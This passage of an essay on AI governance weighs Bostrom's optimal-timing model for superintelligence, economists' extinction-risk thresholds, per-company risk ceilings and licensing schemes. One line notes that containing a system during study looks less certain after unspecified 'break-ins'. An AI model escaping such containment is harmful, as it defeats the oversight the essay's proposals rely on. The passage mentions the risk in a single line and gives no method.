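At a 20 percent risk, a year's delay is worthwhile if safety research removes about a tenth of that risk. That is a modest reduction, and Bostrom's own calculations often support some delay. In his basic model, if research cut a 20 percent risk by a tenth every year, the best wait would be about eight months. If it halved the risk every year, the best wait would be about two and a half years. If it cut the risk by only 1 percent a year, he would launch at once, because waiting would achieve too little.

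These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, a year's delay would be worthwhile even if it cut a 20 percent risk only to 19.7 percent. Counting future generations changes the answer much more. If humanity could otherwise last another million years, losing one of them would hardly matter, and a reduction of less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point would justify the delay. Bostrom deliberately counts only people who are alive now. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he would not argue that this view is correct, but thinks it could be part of a better one.

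Economists who weigh consumption instead of years of life can get a very different answer. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner acting for the whole of society would accept a one-off risk of extinction only if it were below 0.28 percent. No company could show with present methods that it had met such a limit, whereas Bostrom's limit of 97 percent would allow almost anything. Much of the disagreement is about what to value, which technical knowledge can't settle.

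Bostrom's work therefore gives less support to the companies than it may seem to. He acknowledges that people's interests differ: the old and the sick gain most from an early launch, while the young and healthy can wait. People also don't always want what the calculation recommends for them. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58, calls the case for speeding up "abhorrent" in present circumstances and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. A company has no authority to choose between these groups, even if it could calculate the best date perfectly.

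Bostrom would prefer to move quickly until such a system exists and then pause before deploying it fully, since researchers learn most from studying the system itself. That assumes the developer can contain the system during the study, which looks less certain after the summer's break-ins. He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong, most of which resemble the backfire arguments against PauseAI. He worries most that an international ban could become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere else.

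### Dividing the decision

Few people want officials to decide everything about AI, or want to leave all decisions about extinction to executives. One compromise is for the state to set the test and the company to show that it has passed. Bostrom thinks this might be better in theory than an outright ban, but he doubts that anyone could specify the criteria precisely enough.

A forecasting group called the AI Futures Project has suggested limiting each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, for example to 1 percent a month as judged by outside assessors. A company exactly at that limit for 18 months would run a total risk of about 17 percent. If five companies did so independently, the risk that at least one caused a catastrophe would be about 60 percent. No company could control this combined risk by keeping to its own limit. A state would have to set the overall limit and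 divide it among the companies.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) examines what happens if a regulator promises both a monthly ceiling on risk and a maximum delay. In his main scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed, and the regulator allows at most 12 more so that a rival country can't catch up. Without new safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling permits, so researchers have to halve the danger 5.8 times. Even with all the company's computing power, that takes about 17 of the 30 months available. The regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, and nobody has measured how productive it is.

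Gan's company could do safety research first and start its original development schedule later. If its computing power quadruples every year, a one-year delay cuts the share it needs for development from half to an eighth, leaving the rest for safety. At the lowest productivity at which this version of his plan works, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. The 75 percent is the AI Futures Project's judgment, not a measurement, and 8 percent is still far more than most regulators would accept. But the example shows that a state could set the limit and leave the research plan to the company, which knows more about it.

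A different compromise lets companies decide on models below a certain threshold and states decide on those above it. This would keep officials out of most AI research and let a small expert staff concentrate on a few models. It also fits premise 1, because a model that can do only limited damage is a matter for ordinary liability law. The threshold is hard to set, however, since one based on FLOP is easy to enforce but is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

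The United States has so far tried something weaker. An executive order of June 2026 directed agencies to develop a classified test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". According to the Internet Governance Project, developers could then give the government confidential access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Officials set the test, but companies don't have to take it, and the program applies only to finished models.

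Under a licensing system, the company has to apply to train a model and the state has to agree, so either can prevent the training run. Under present American law, the company can usually decide alone. If a government took over the leading companies or ordered them to build a military model, the state could decide alone, and the companies would lose their right to refuse. The Pentagon dispute is a reason to keep that right even if states gain the power to forbid a model.
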